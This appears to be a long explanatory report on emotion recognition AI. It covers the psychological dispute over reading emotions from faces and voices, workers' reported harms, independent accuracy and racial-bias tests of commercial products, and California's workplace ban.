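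Vendors' published accuracy figures don't settle the comparison either. Noldus reported that FaceReader scored between 96 and 100 per cent, depending on the emotion, when compared with trained annotators, but that measures only agreement about expressions. Employers also have a third option, which is to judge candidates on something other than their apparent emotions. HireVue chose this option when it dropped facial analysis, having concluded that for most jobs the visual data had far less to do with performance than the rest of its assessment.

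### Software that manipulates

*Smile for the Camera* (2017), a paper on privacy and policy, states the second objection directly. It argues that emotion AI offers "new methods to manipulate individuals", for example by using their "micro-reactions" to target them with political propaganda or trick them into giving up passwords. The research article *My Boss the Computer* (2021) goes further and treats the exploitation of emotion in political communication as something that has already happened.

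The vendors partly agree with the critics. Hume's committee excludes manipulation and psychological warfare from the uses it will support, which makes little sense unless someone thinks the software could help with them. Companies that sell emotion scores to advertisers also can't easily deny the danger, because they would have to say that the scores have no bearing on what people buy. The vendors' main defence is that they forbid bad uses, but a ban works only as far as it is enforced. They can also argue that influence is not always manipulation.

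Experiments can test how much a seller gains from knowing a person's mood or personality, and most of the well-known ones are about personality.

### Harm without error

Dincer and Crawford also argue that emotion recognition would threaten human dignity "even if the technology worked as companies claim it does". A worker who is furious about a new rota can normally decide whether to tell the boss, but accurate software would take away that choice by revealing the anger.

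Critics say the software cannot read emotions, so it is hard to see how it could also invade emotional privacy, as they claim. Part of the answer is that the camera records the face whether or not the label is right. A false label can also do damage, as false gossip does, if "depressed" ends up in a personnel file. But the complaint that a company has learned someone's real feelings depends on the label being accurate.

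Some vendors reply that their software never identifies anyone. Dincer and Crawford cite Andrew McStay, a British scholar of emotional AI, who argues that a person's inner experience is valuable in itself and that companies should not appropriate it, even anonymously. This argument will not convince readers who think privacy is about being identified.

Their point about training data is stronger. Early systems learned from actors' posed expressions, which are a poor guide to real feelings. To do better, developers need recordings of people reacting naturally, so a company that tries to answer the complaint about accuracy this way has to watch more people. Disney filmed audiences at 150 showings of nine films, and Intel filmed students in classrooms.

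### What workers expect and report

The most direct evidence on harm at work comes from a University of Michigan group, some of whose members also studied the 229 hiring vendors. Nazanin Andalibi, a member of the group, summarises its work in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025).

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) surveyed 395 US adults about hypothetical uses of emotion AI by employers. A third saw no benefit to themselves. Those who did still had serious worries, including loss of privacy and autonomy and a further shift of power to the employer. Vendors promise better performance and well-being, but respondents expected both to get worse because they would be anxious and distracted by trying to get favourable readings from the system. They also expected to do more emotional labour, the work of managing one's feelings and displaying the ones a job demands.

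Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) interviewed 14 US job seekers who had done interviews that used emotion AI, such as recorded video interviews. Some feared that the software would mark women down if they didn't smile more. Others worried that employers or vendors would sell or leak the results. They described putting on emotions that felt unnatural because the system might score them higher for it. They appreciated only that they could do the interview remotely and in their own time, which Andalibi points out doesn't require AI.

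These studies are good evidence of what people fear and the kinds of harm they describe, but weaker evidence of how often the harm occurs. The survey asked about imagined workplaces, and neither study measured whether anyone's work got worse. A rejected candidate also cannot know whether the software was to blame.

Other evidence suggests that the worries are widespread and that people act on them. The non-profit Partnership on AI cites a 2019 British poll in which 4 per cent approved of employers analysing candidates' faces for personality and mood. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that AI interviews are so common in South Korea that job coaches often make clients rehearse for them. *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes call-centre software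 that tells workers during calls to sound happier or more empathetic.

Performing for the software is a greater burden for some candidates than for others. Dincer and Crawford give the example of a Black candidate who smiles wider and longer because the software may classify a neutral face as hostile. Someone with Moebius syndrome, which can paralyse the muscles of the face, may be unable to smile and may have to disclose the condition to a prospective employer to avoid a bad score.

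### Can software be both invalid and manipulative?

*Smile for the Camera* calls emotional signals "subtle, ambiguous, and simply complicated" and also warns that companies will use them to manipulate people. Vendors might fairly object that these claims conflict, since a company that cannot tell what people feel should find it hard to exploit their feelings.

The two claims are compatible, because a manipulator doesn't need the label to be right. Suppose a mobile game scores its players' voices for "distress" and the company finds that high scorers buy more extra lives. The score may be picking up tiredness or a cold. The company can still offer extra lives whenever the score rises, and test on two groups of players whether this increases sales. The score predicts spending even though it has no construct validity as a measure of distress.

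Scale also matters, because a product that is worthless for judging one person can still be profitable for influencing many. If an emotion score raises the share of people who buy something from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent, the seller gains 2,000 customers for every million people it reaches, even though the score is almost no guide to any individual. It would be absurd for a recruiter to reject a candidate on such weak evidence. Researchers cited by Dincer and Crawford draw a similar distinction, saying that a tool might show that a film scene pleases audiences but not that a particular viewer is happy.

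If emotion scores are pure noise, a seller who uses them to time an offer gains no more than one who picks a moment at random. Critics who compare emotion recognition to phrenology and also credit it with unprecedented power over voters are claiming too much, unless they mean different products. Personality profiles, for instance, may predict behaviour where face scores fail.

### Accuracy and belief

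The harm also depends on whether the buyer trusts the product enough to act on it. The table sets out the four combinations.

| | The buyer acts on the scores | The buyer ignores the scores |
|---|---|---|
| **The scores are accurate** | The buyer learns what people would rather hide, and can exploit it | The recordings remain, and someone else may obtain them and use them |
| **The scores are inaccurate** | People suffer for feelings they never had, and the buyer pays for false information | The buyer wastes money, but can still cite a bad score as a pretext |

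Critics who call for a ban worry mainly that buyers will believe inaccurate scores. Between 2016 and 2019, Hungary, Latvia and Greece piloted iBorderCtrl, a system that looked for signs of lying in travellers' faces. Its developers had trained it on 32 actors playing truthful and deceptive people. Dincer and Crawford cite research which found that such signs distinguish liars no better than guessing. If ten travellers in 1,000 are lying and the software has a 50% chance of flagging each traveller, it will flag about 500 people, of whom about 495 are honest.

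Accurate scores would spare the honest travellers, but in other settings they would make things worse. A manager who announces a pay cut on a video call could use them to see who is really angry and identify likely union organisers. Isaac Bryan, the California legislator behind the bill, worries about this kind of inference.

Buyers who ignore the scores do the least damage, but they still do some. A manager who thinks the software is rubbish can still cite a low "engagement" score to justify sacking someone for another reason. Workers seldom know whether the manager looks at the scores, so they may keep smiling at the camera. The pressure to perform can therefore arise in all four cases.

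### Accessibility and driver safety

Microsoft withdrew its general emotion-recognition service in June 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and the difficulty of applying the inferences across regions and groups. It kept the feature in Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings aloud to people with impaired vision. McStay criticised the exception, since the science is no better in that app. But the stakes are different, because the app tells its user roughly what a sighted person would notice anyway, and a mistake usually leads to an awkward conversation instead of a lost job.

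The case for monitoring drivers is stronger still, and regulators have encouraged it. Dincer and Crawford mention a European requirement for distraction detection in vehicles and a US law mandating drunk-driving detection. They object that an older driver might have to hold her face in a certain way to avoid a false fatigue warning and a higher insurance premium. That is a good reason to keep the data from insurers, but it does little to justify removing the alarm. The benefits probably don't depend on emotion recognition anyway, since drowsiness and distraction are not emotions. A carmaker could drop the "road rage" feature that Affectiva launched in 2018 and keep the drowsiness alarm.

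### From calls for a ban to a law

Dincer and Crawford want a ban because they doubt consent can work. A vendor that cannot say what its software measures cannot properly inform anyone, and a student who objects to a monitored classroom may have no other school to attend. Andalibi supports the EU's ban on emotion AI in workplaces and schools, and thinks US rules should also cover other settings such as health care, where she fears patients would lose influence over their treatment.

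The founder of a British company developing emotional-response technology backed AI Now's 2019 call for restrictions, according to Fudzilla (2019), but wanted them to be nuanced enough not to hamper all work in the field.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed several laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, with a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. AI Now had aimed at important decisions, but this ban goes further in that it applies even if the employer makes no decision based on the score.

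The Assembly committee's analysis had called such inferences "scientifically questionable", but the law has no exception for accurate products, so it fits the argument about harm at work better than the argument about bad science. Local governments had objected that an early draft might cover ordinary tools such as security cameras, and the final text allows surveillance for safety. It also defines an employee as someone an employer employs, which seems to leave out job applicants, the people Pyle and colleagues interviewed.

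## Whether emotions can be inferred from faces and voices

Psychologists agree that faces and voices carry information, but since the 1960s they have disagreed about how much a stranger can learn about a feeling from the face or voice alone. The California committee took a side in this dispute when it called emotion inference "scientifically questionable". The products reflect the dispute too. AFFDEX takes its formulas from the tradition that Ekman founded, while Alan Cowen of Hume AI helped to develop a rival theory. Barrett and her colleagues doubt that any facial expression has a fixed emotional meaning.

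### The basic-emotion view

Ekman's view, known as basic emotion theory, is that people evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own facial signal. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In this view, the signals and the ability to read them evolved together, because a signal is useful only if others understand it.

Supporters of the theory describe a prototype for each emotion, a core pattern around which real expressions vary. The prototype for anger is a lowered brow, glaring or narrowed eyes and tightened lips, but one angry person may not lower their brow and another may also open their mouth. If an angry person smiles, supporters attribute the smile to something other than the anger, such as an effort to stay calm or a display rule, which is a social norm about which feelings to show.

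Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. He asked people to show how they would look in various situations. One, according to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, was the death of their child. He then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose one of six emotion words for each face. The students chose the intended word more often than chance for happiness, sadness, anger and disgust, but not for fear or surprise.

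Other laboratories have mostly asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a posed face. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) that covered 87 experiments and more than 22,000 people from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, people chose the expected word 72 to 93 per cent of the time when the poser came from their own culture, and 58 to 88 per cent of the time when the poser came from another.

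People born blind cannot have copied expressions by sight, yet in 13 studies published since 1980 their spontaneous expressions were similar to those of sighted people. This suggests that expressions are partly inborn, but blind people can also learn about them from conversation and books, and both groups made the textbook expressions for emotions with weak reliability at best.

### What the labelling experiments measure

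In 83 of the 87 pooled experiments, people had to choose from a short list of answers, which helps them in ways unrelated to reading emotions. If "happy" is the only pleasant word on the list, anyone who sees that a smile is pleasant will choose it. People also eliminate words they have already used. A participant who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled cannot say so, although people readily see puzzlement or determination in a scowl when the experimenter tells a story about it.

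People agree less about which emotion a face shows when they can answer in their own words, and less still in remote societies. Early experiments in the South Pacific, published between 1969 and 1975, mostly supported Ekman, but most experiments in remote societies published since 2008 have found weak support or none. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, asked which of two faces matched a short story, beat chance only when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. Sorenson, a co-author of Ekman's early work, reported that when participants gave answers such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead.

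These problems weaken the evidence for universal labels, but they don't show that the theory is wrong about the faces people make. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have treated three separate questions as one: which faces people make, how accurately others read the feelings behind them, and how others respond to a face's appearance. An experiment with posed photographs can answer only the third, because the posers probably weren't feeling the emotions.

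The same confusion affects the collections of faces that researchers use. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* points out that these collections label a face angry if most people call it angry. There is little evidence that people make that face when they are angry, or that it predicts what they will do next. Software that companies train on such labels has the same problem.

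### The 2019 review

Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on both the faces people make and the emotions others see in them. They concentrated on the six basic emotions because researchers have published about ten times as many experiments on these as on any others. The review covered adults in industrial countries and remote societies, children, and people born blind.

They judged the evidence on reliability, specificity and generalisability, and Recital 44 of the EU AI Act also cites failures on these tests. Following earlier researchers, they called a rate of 70 per cent or more strong, 40 to 69 per cent moderate, and 20 to 39 per cent weak. They could not judge validity because almost no study tests it. To test it, a researcher would need a way to identify an emotion such as anger without relying on anyone's opinion, and no such measure exists. Skin conductance, for instance, may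 rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry.

Their main evidence on adults is a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In most of these studies, researchers tried to evoke an emotion, for example with a film clip, and recorded the face. The expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Reliability was therefore weak, and specificity was mostly unknown because few researchers had counted how often people made the same face without the emotion.

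The results differ a good deal between emotions. The last column of the table gives the findings of *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), in which Rainer Reisenzein and his co-authors reviewed the laboratory evidence for each emotion. The two middle columns give labelling results, one from the American students who were shown the Fore videotapes and the other from a study in which speakers of six languages described faces in their own words.

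| Emotion | Textbook face | Students who chose the intended word for Fore faces | Free answers that matched the expected word | Does the face accompany the feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Scowl | 51% | 40% | Seldom, on very limited evidence |
| Disgust | Wrinkled nose | 46% | 25% | In a minority of cases |
| Fear | Wide eyes and a gasp | 18% | 35% | Seldom, on very limited evidence |
| Happiness | Smile | 73% | 49% | Often for amusement, less for other pleasant feelings |
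| Sadness | Frown | 68% | 37% | Perhaps often in specific situations, on one study |
| Surprise | Raised brows and open mouth | 27% | 32% | In a minority of cases |

The strongest evidence for the basic-emotion view comes from people smiling at something funny. The evidence therefore supports a film studio checking whether an audience laughed at a joke more than it supports an employer looking for anger.

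### How often angry people scowl

Writers who cite the review usually say that angry people scowl either about 25 or about 35 per cent of the time. The higher figure matches the top of the range in the adult meta-analysis, where the expected facial expression appeared in 11 to 35 per cent of episodes, depending on the emotion.

The figure of 25 is harder to trace. The review's average for all six emotions is 22 per cent, and its closest figure for anger is 24 per cent, from a study of one-year-olds. An experimenter held the babies' arms still to anger them, and 24 per cent made the textbook angry face. More than half made the face that is supposed to show surprise. This is very weak evidence about adults, and the babies may not have been angry.

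All of these rates are weak by the review's standard. They also measure how often angry people scowl, whereas a manager has to judge whether a scowling person is angry.

### One set of numbers, two conclusions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) published a stricter version of their adult meta-analysis. When they counted only complete expressions, coded movement by movement, emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. The rate rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions, such as a lowered brow without tight lips. They concluded that there was no meaningful association between emotion and expression.

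Witkower, Rule and Tracy disagreed in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), arguing that the same data show a substantial association, as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of pooled effects in social and personality psychology.

Both sides have a point because they use different standards. A correlation of 0.31 would be a respectable result for a psychologist studying whether scowling is related to anger. But it means that the strength of the emotion accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the strength of the expression, which is far too little to judge whether a particular worker is angry.

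Studies outside the laboratory have not supported the theory much more strongly, even though they avoid a fair objection to laboratory film clips, which produce mild feelings and give people nobody to signal to. Researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won their matches and looked for the full smile, with raised cheeks, that supposedly marks real happiness. Only eight of 55 winners made it in one study, and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did. This fits a different theory, that people use their faces mainly to influence others.

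### The actor study

Barrett's laboratory next studied professional actors. Most posing studies give untrained volunteers a sentence such as "your cousin has just died", which encourages a stereotypical frown. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

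The study used 604 photographs of 155 actors portraying written scenes. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people online read the scenes and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers classified each scene by its highest-rated emotion, and three trained coders recorded the facial movements in the photographs.

The researchers then gave each photograph a match score, with 1 for a perfect match. They doubled the number of movements that the actor's face shared with the textbook face, and divided by the total number of movements in the two faces. If the textbook face for anger has four movements and an actor makes three, two of them shared, the score is 4 divided by 7, or 0.57.

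The typical reliability score was below 0.4, the threshold for "moderate", for nine of the 13 emotions. It was moderate for fear, happiness, surprise and awe, though only two scenes fell under awe. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenes, which Le Mau and colleagues say is close to the rate among people who are really angry. Half of the scowls came from scenes that were not about anger. When the researchers kept only the most intense scenes, the average share of textbook expressions that appeared in scenes about a different emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent.

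Another group of participants judged the emotion in the photographs, either alone or together with the scene. Ratings of the face and scene together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone, and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The scene influenced the combined ratings more, although people did not ignore the face.

This is useful evidence against simple formulas, but its limits bias it towards the critics' side. Schatz's actors were developing a character for an art book and may have avoided clichés. They probably didn't feel the emotions, and a photograph leaves out movement, which helps people interpret faces.

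A score of 0.7, the threshold for strong reliability, would also have been hard to reach even if the actors had made exactly the expected expressions, because two coders of the same photograph typically agreed at only 0.71, and at 0.53 for sadness. Coding errors matter less for the finding that half of the scowls were not about anger, unless the coders missed more scowls in angry scenes than in others.

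### Semantic space theory

Cowen and Dacher Keltner, both on Hume's ethics committee, think the basic-emotion list is too short. In their approach, semantic space theory, researchers ask large numbers of people to describe thousands of photographs, recordings or film clips. They then use statistical methods to estimate how many separate dimensions are needed to account for the answers, and what to call them. For example, "awed" and "surprised" count as one dimension if people always apply them to the same faces, and as two if people consistently apply only one of them to some faces.

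Cowen and Keltner have found that many boundaries between emotion categories are gradual, so a face can look partly awed and partly surprised. In their rating studies, people distinguished 28 kinds of emotion in photographs of faces and bodies, and 24 in short wordless sounds such as sighs and shrieks. These counts describe only the emotions that observers perceive.

The theory's most prominent study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), applied the method outside the laboratory. It used machine learning because people would take too long to watch enough everyday footage, as Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains. The study analysed about six million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Northwest Education's *16 Common Facial Expressions Worldwide*. Software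 scored each clip for 16 expressions, and the researchers worked out which expressions tended to occur in which settings, such as weddings or sporting competitions. They found that these associations were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world.

Anwar wrote in a University of California press release that people from different cultures share about 70 per cent of the expressions they use in different situations. The study measured how far the links between expressions and settings were the same from region to region, which is a narrower finding. It does not mean that 70 per cent of guests at a wedding make the same expression. In the same press release, Keltner said the results supported Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces.

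Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay critical of emotion AI, uses the study as an example of confusing a facial movement with its meaning. The software learned from labels supplied by human raters, so its scores reflect how those raters saw the faces. Nobody could ask the people in the clips how they felt.

The study is strong evidence that people around the world make similar faces in similar settings, but it doesn't show what they feel. If judo winners smile mostly because they are facing a crowd, smiling will be associated with sport whether or not the winners are happy.

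A later experiment answers part of this objection. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compares 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan, with what the viewers said they felt. It took 21 dimensions to describe the feelings they reported, and their faces predicted at least 12 of them. This is probably the best evidence that a company selling expression scores could cite, because it checks faces against people's own accounts of their feelings.

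The researchers also found "massive individual differences", however. A pattern can be clear across 45,000 reactions and still be of little use for judging one viewer. The differences between emotions can also be small. In *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, cheek raising was 28 per cent more likely for amusement than across the whole set. If 25 in 100 people raised their cheeks overall, 32 in 100 amused people would, so a raised cheek would be weak evidence of amusement. The researchers call these effects small, though they expect larger ones when pleasant emotions are compared with unpleasant ones.

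### Voices

Researchers have studied faces much more than voices as signs of what people feel. Some evidence reviewed by Barrett and colleagues suggests that the voice may be a better signal of anger than the face. In one study, researchers filmed families at home for four days. In angry situations, such as squabbles between siblings, children raised their voices 42 per cent of the time and whined 21 per cent, but scowled only 16 per cent. The researchers' explanation was that a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

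A caregiver's tone of voice has more effect than the caregiver's face on what 14-month-old infants will touch. But the infants may be responding only to whether the tone is pleasant or unpleasant. A raised voice also doesn't reliably indicate a particular emotion, since people shout to be heard over a vacuum cleaner.

Cross-cultural evidence is limited. In one study, 23 Shuar people in Ecuador matched recorded voices to faces. The results weakly supported the basic-emotion view, but the participants took the test in Spanish, their second language. The listening studies that Hume AI cites don't fill this gap, because they examine which emotions listeners hear in a voice rather than whether the speaker feels them.

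The most informative result for software is still the gap El-Tawil and colleagues found between listeners' ratings and speakers' own. The words matched the speakers' accounts more closely than the sound did, so a call centre might learn more about a caller's mood from their words than from their tone.

### A scowl when anger is rare

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, connects how often angry people scowl with how often scowling people are angry:

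P(angry, given a scowl) = (a × s) ÷ (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

Here *a* is the share of moments in which the person is angry, *s* is how often they scowl when angry, and *f* is how often they scowl when not angry.

The actor study gives rough values for *s* and *f*. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the 128 scenes classified as anger, or about 38 scenes, so *s* is 0.30. Half of all scowls were in other scenes. That means actors also scowled in about 38 of the remaining 476 scenes out of 604, or 8 per cent, so *f* is 0.08. The photographs were posed, so these values only illustrate the calculation.

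Suppose that an office worker is angry in an assumed 2 per cent of moments, and that a camera checks 10,000 moments and never misreads a scowl. The worker is angry in 200 of those moments and scowls in 60 of the 200. In the other 9,800, the worker scowls 784 times for other reasons, such as reading small print. The camera reports 844 scowls, of which 60, or 7 per cent, come from anger. It also misses 140 of the 200 angry moments.

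The scowl was some evidence of anger, since it raised the probability from 2 to 7 per cent. But a manager who treated each alert as anger would be wrong 93 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the situation when the face stays the same.

| Share of moments in which the person is angry | Probability of anger, given a scowl |
|---|---|
| 2% (a quiet office, by assumption) | 7% |
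| 10% | 29% |
| 21% (the actors' scenes) | 50% |
| 50% (a heated argument, by assumption) | 79% |

When anger is rare, specificity matters more than reliability. If the worker scowled in 90 per cent of angry moments, the probability that a scowl in the quiet office meant anger would rise only to 19 per cent. If the worker instead scowled in just 1 per cent of calm moments, it would rise to 38 per cent. Most studies have not measured specificity.

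The calculation supports el Kaliouby's argument that expressions need context. It also shows that much of the accuracy would come from the context itself. Someone who knows that two people are having a heated argument could guess that either of them is angry and be right half the time without seeing their faces.

### Where the sides agree and what would decide the dispute

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a commentary published with the 2019 review, Tracy and her co-authors said that most scientists think expressions are meaningful even if they do not match six emotions one to one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett and her co-authors also say that faces carry meaning, and neither side defends inferring anger from a single scowl.

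Some supporters of the evolutionary view have also dropped the claim that every evolved emotion has a universal facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can evolve without one because showing a feeling is not always to a person's advantage. Jealousy and regret, for example, seem to have no distinctive expression. Newer versions of basic emotion theory also accept that context can affect how people read a face, but they still treat the prototypical expression as a signal of a specific emotion, as *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* explains.

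Researchers still disagree about what the variation means. Basic-emotion theorists think that an angry person who laughs is departing from a core pattern, perhaps because of manners or self-control. Barrett thinks that there is no core pattern and that laughing may be useful in that situation. Semantic space theorists expect many more than six patterns, with gradual boundaries, and think that these are largely shared across cultures. The data fit all three accounts moderately well, because most experiments use one typical situation for each emotion and record only the face.

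A better experiment would follow several hundred people in different countries through ordinary life for some weeks. It would record their faces, voices and situations at random moments as well as emotional ones, because the random moments are needed to estimate how often people scowl when they are not angry. Participants would describe their feelings soon afterwards in their own words. Both camps have asked for parts of this. Barrett and colleagues want researchers to study individuals in depth across many situations, and Tracy and her co-authors want them to measure the body and voice along with the face.

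The researchers would then build models from some of the people and situations and test them on the rest. One would use only the textbook faces, another would learn as many expression categories as the data supported, and a third would use the situation but not the face. The main measures would be how much adding the face improves on predictions from the situation alone, and whether the improvement is similar in a kitchen, a courtroom and a football stadium. Basic emotion theory predicts that a scowl will point towards anger in all three, whereas Barrett's account predicts that a rule learned in the kitchen will often fail in the stadium. If a model with 20 or more categories predicted the feelings of new people in new countries, that would favour Cowen and Keltner's view.

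The experiment would still need a standard for what someone felt, and people sometimes misreport their emotions or are unaware of them. Recording what people did next would help, because a face that really shows anger should predict an argument or a slammed door better than a neutral face does. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on how large an effect counts as success. Otherwise, one could again point out that the association is far above chance, and the other that it is far too weak to judge a person by.

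## How commercial products perform in independent tests

A company considering emotion software can check whether a product's labels for faces or voices at least match people's judgments, even before psychologists settle their dispute. Independent researchers have tested this only occasionally, and vendors have since withdrawn or replaced several of the tested products, so the older results are not a guide to what is on sale now.

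### Eight facial products and fourteen observers

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020), the widest comparison of facial products, tested eight of them on 937 short videos. In about half the videos, people at a university in New York State were told to act out the six basic emotions. In the rest, students in Texas reacted to a ten-minute reel of film and television scenes, and the creators of the Texas collection selected the moments that looked to them like one of the six emotions. Fourteen people also watched all 937 videos and chose an emotion, or "no/other emotion", for each.

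The table shows how often each product's top-scoring emotion matched the label on the video. The last two rows are simple calculations for comparison.

| Who or what chose the label | Share of videos that matched |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 72% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 62% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 57% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55% |
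| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 53% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 49% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48% |
| Answering "happiness" every time | 29% |
| Guessing at random among six emotions | 17% |

All eight products did much better than guessing and clearly worse than people. But the test provides almost no evidence about spontaneous anger, which an employer or a call centre would most like to detect, because only three of the Texas videos are labelled as anger, compared with 196 labelled as happiness. Nobody asked the students in those videos what they felt, so a student who laughed nervously at a frightening scene could count as happy. A match therefore means that the product agreed with other onlookers or, for the acted videos, with the instruction to the actor.

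The ranking is also out of date. Apple bought Emotient, Microsoft closed its service, and Affectiva's new owner has published a successor to Affdex.

### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Products get their best results on posed faces. In earlier tests that Dupré and colleagues summarise, Facet recognised 97 per cent of posed expressions in photographs, FaceReader 89 per cent and Affdex 73 per cent. Facet's figure fell to 63 per cent on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. An earlier version of Facet recognised 89 per cent of intense, textbook expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 per cent.

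In the 2020 comparison, the two best products came close to the human observers on the acted videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones. Products and people tended to confuse the same emotions on acted videos, but their mistakes were much less alike on spontaneous ones, which suggests that the products were not using the same cues as people.

Researchers can go on citing high figures for years. *Overconfident, but angry at least* (2025), which measured expressions with FaceReader, justifies that choice partly by the developer's own figure of 96 per cent. It also cites a validation study as having found FaceReader the best product of its time, although Dupré and colleagues describe that study as a test of Facet and Affdex.

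Voice models show a similar gap. El-Tawil and colleagues tested their audio model, a research model rather than a product, on acted conversations as well as the unscripted monologues described earlier. The table gives the model's agreement with each set of ratings, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Ratings the model had to predict | Acted conversations | Unscripted monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' ratings, calm to excited | 0.61 | 0.48 |
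| Speakers' own ratings, calm to excited | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Listeners' ratings, negative to positive | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Speakers' own ratings, negative to positive | 0.42 | 0.26 |

On acted speech, the model seems to predict speakers' own ratings almost as well as it predicts listeners' ratings. On unscripted speech, its predictions are almost unrelated to how calm or excited the speakers said they felt. Acting probably explains only part of the difference, because the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, as an onlooker would, while the other speakers rated their feelings right after talking.

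### Scores for Black and white basketball players

A product can match most labels and still score groups of people differently. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared the scores that Face++ and Microsoft's Face API gave to Black and white basketball players. The photographs were the official portraits of 400 NBA players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*.

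Rhue's summary in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, reports that on average Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier, and Microsoft's service still scored them as more contemptuous. For example, Face++ recognised that Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, were both smiling, but it gave Collison nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness, and a far higher anger score than Hayward's.

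Microsoft's service showed a racial gap when the expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. This supports the critics' worry about Black candidates who feel they must smile wider and longer for the camera, because a wider smile would have removed the gap in that service.

The study covers only male athletes in official portraits, and its averages are ratios, which do not show how high the scores were. Matching players on smiles does not control for other differences, such as brow position. But the result matters regardless of what the players felt. If two people smile equally and the software rates one as angrier, a recruiter who relies on it will treat them differently.

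### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Retorio, a Munich company, sold software that estimated job candidates' Big Five scores from a video. Journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested it and published the results in February 2021. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, they first tested one white actress who changed her appearance. She scored as less conscientious with glasses and much less neurotic with a headscarf. Changes to her hair and outfit also altered the results, as did the background of a video.

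Personality is supposed to be fairly stable, so a score that changes when someone puts on glasses fails a basic requirement of a personality measure. A test with one actress can't show how large the effect would be for most candidates, and small differences between her performances may have affected the scores. Even so, the test shows that an employer should have checked whether glasses change the scores.

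Retorio replied that appearance also matters in a normal job interview. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with a template letter that Retorio wrote for its clients to send to staff. The letter says that the software lets an employer see applicants through the eyes of several thousand recruiters, and that "we can eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism" in a controlled way. Software that imitates recruiters will probably also learn their assumptions about people with glasses. In a white paper, Retorio contrasts its method, which starts from displayed behaviour, with questionnaires in which people rate themselves. Its scores are therefore closer to a first impression than most psychographic profiles are.

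One user of the product, quoted in an article on downes.ca, thought the bigger question was whether people are better or worse judges of character than the product. The broadcaster's test cannot show this, but an employer could find out by checking whether the scores predict how well its hires do their jobs.

Retorio now describes its product as an AI coaching platform in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Other systems have the same problem, though. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima* describes a demonstration tool, built by researchers, whose personality scores change with the lighting, a pair of glasses or an image filter. General-purpose models also judge character from faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), GPT-4o chose the face that researchers expected it to find more competent in 88 per cent of 600 trials,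 where chance is 50 per cent. For trustworthiness the figure was 73 per cent, and it fell to chance when the faces differed only slightly. An employer who replaced a specialist product with a chatbot could still get judgements with the same prejudices.

### Tests of voice systems and general models since 2025

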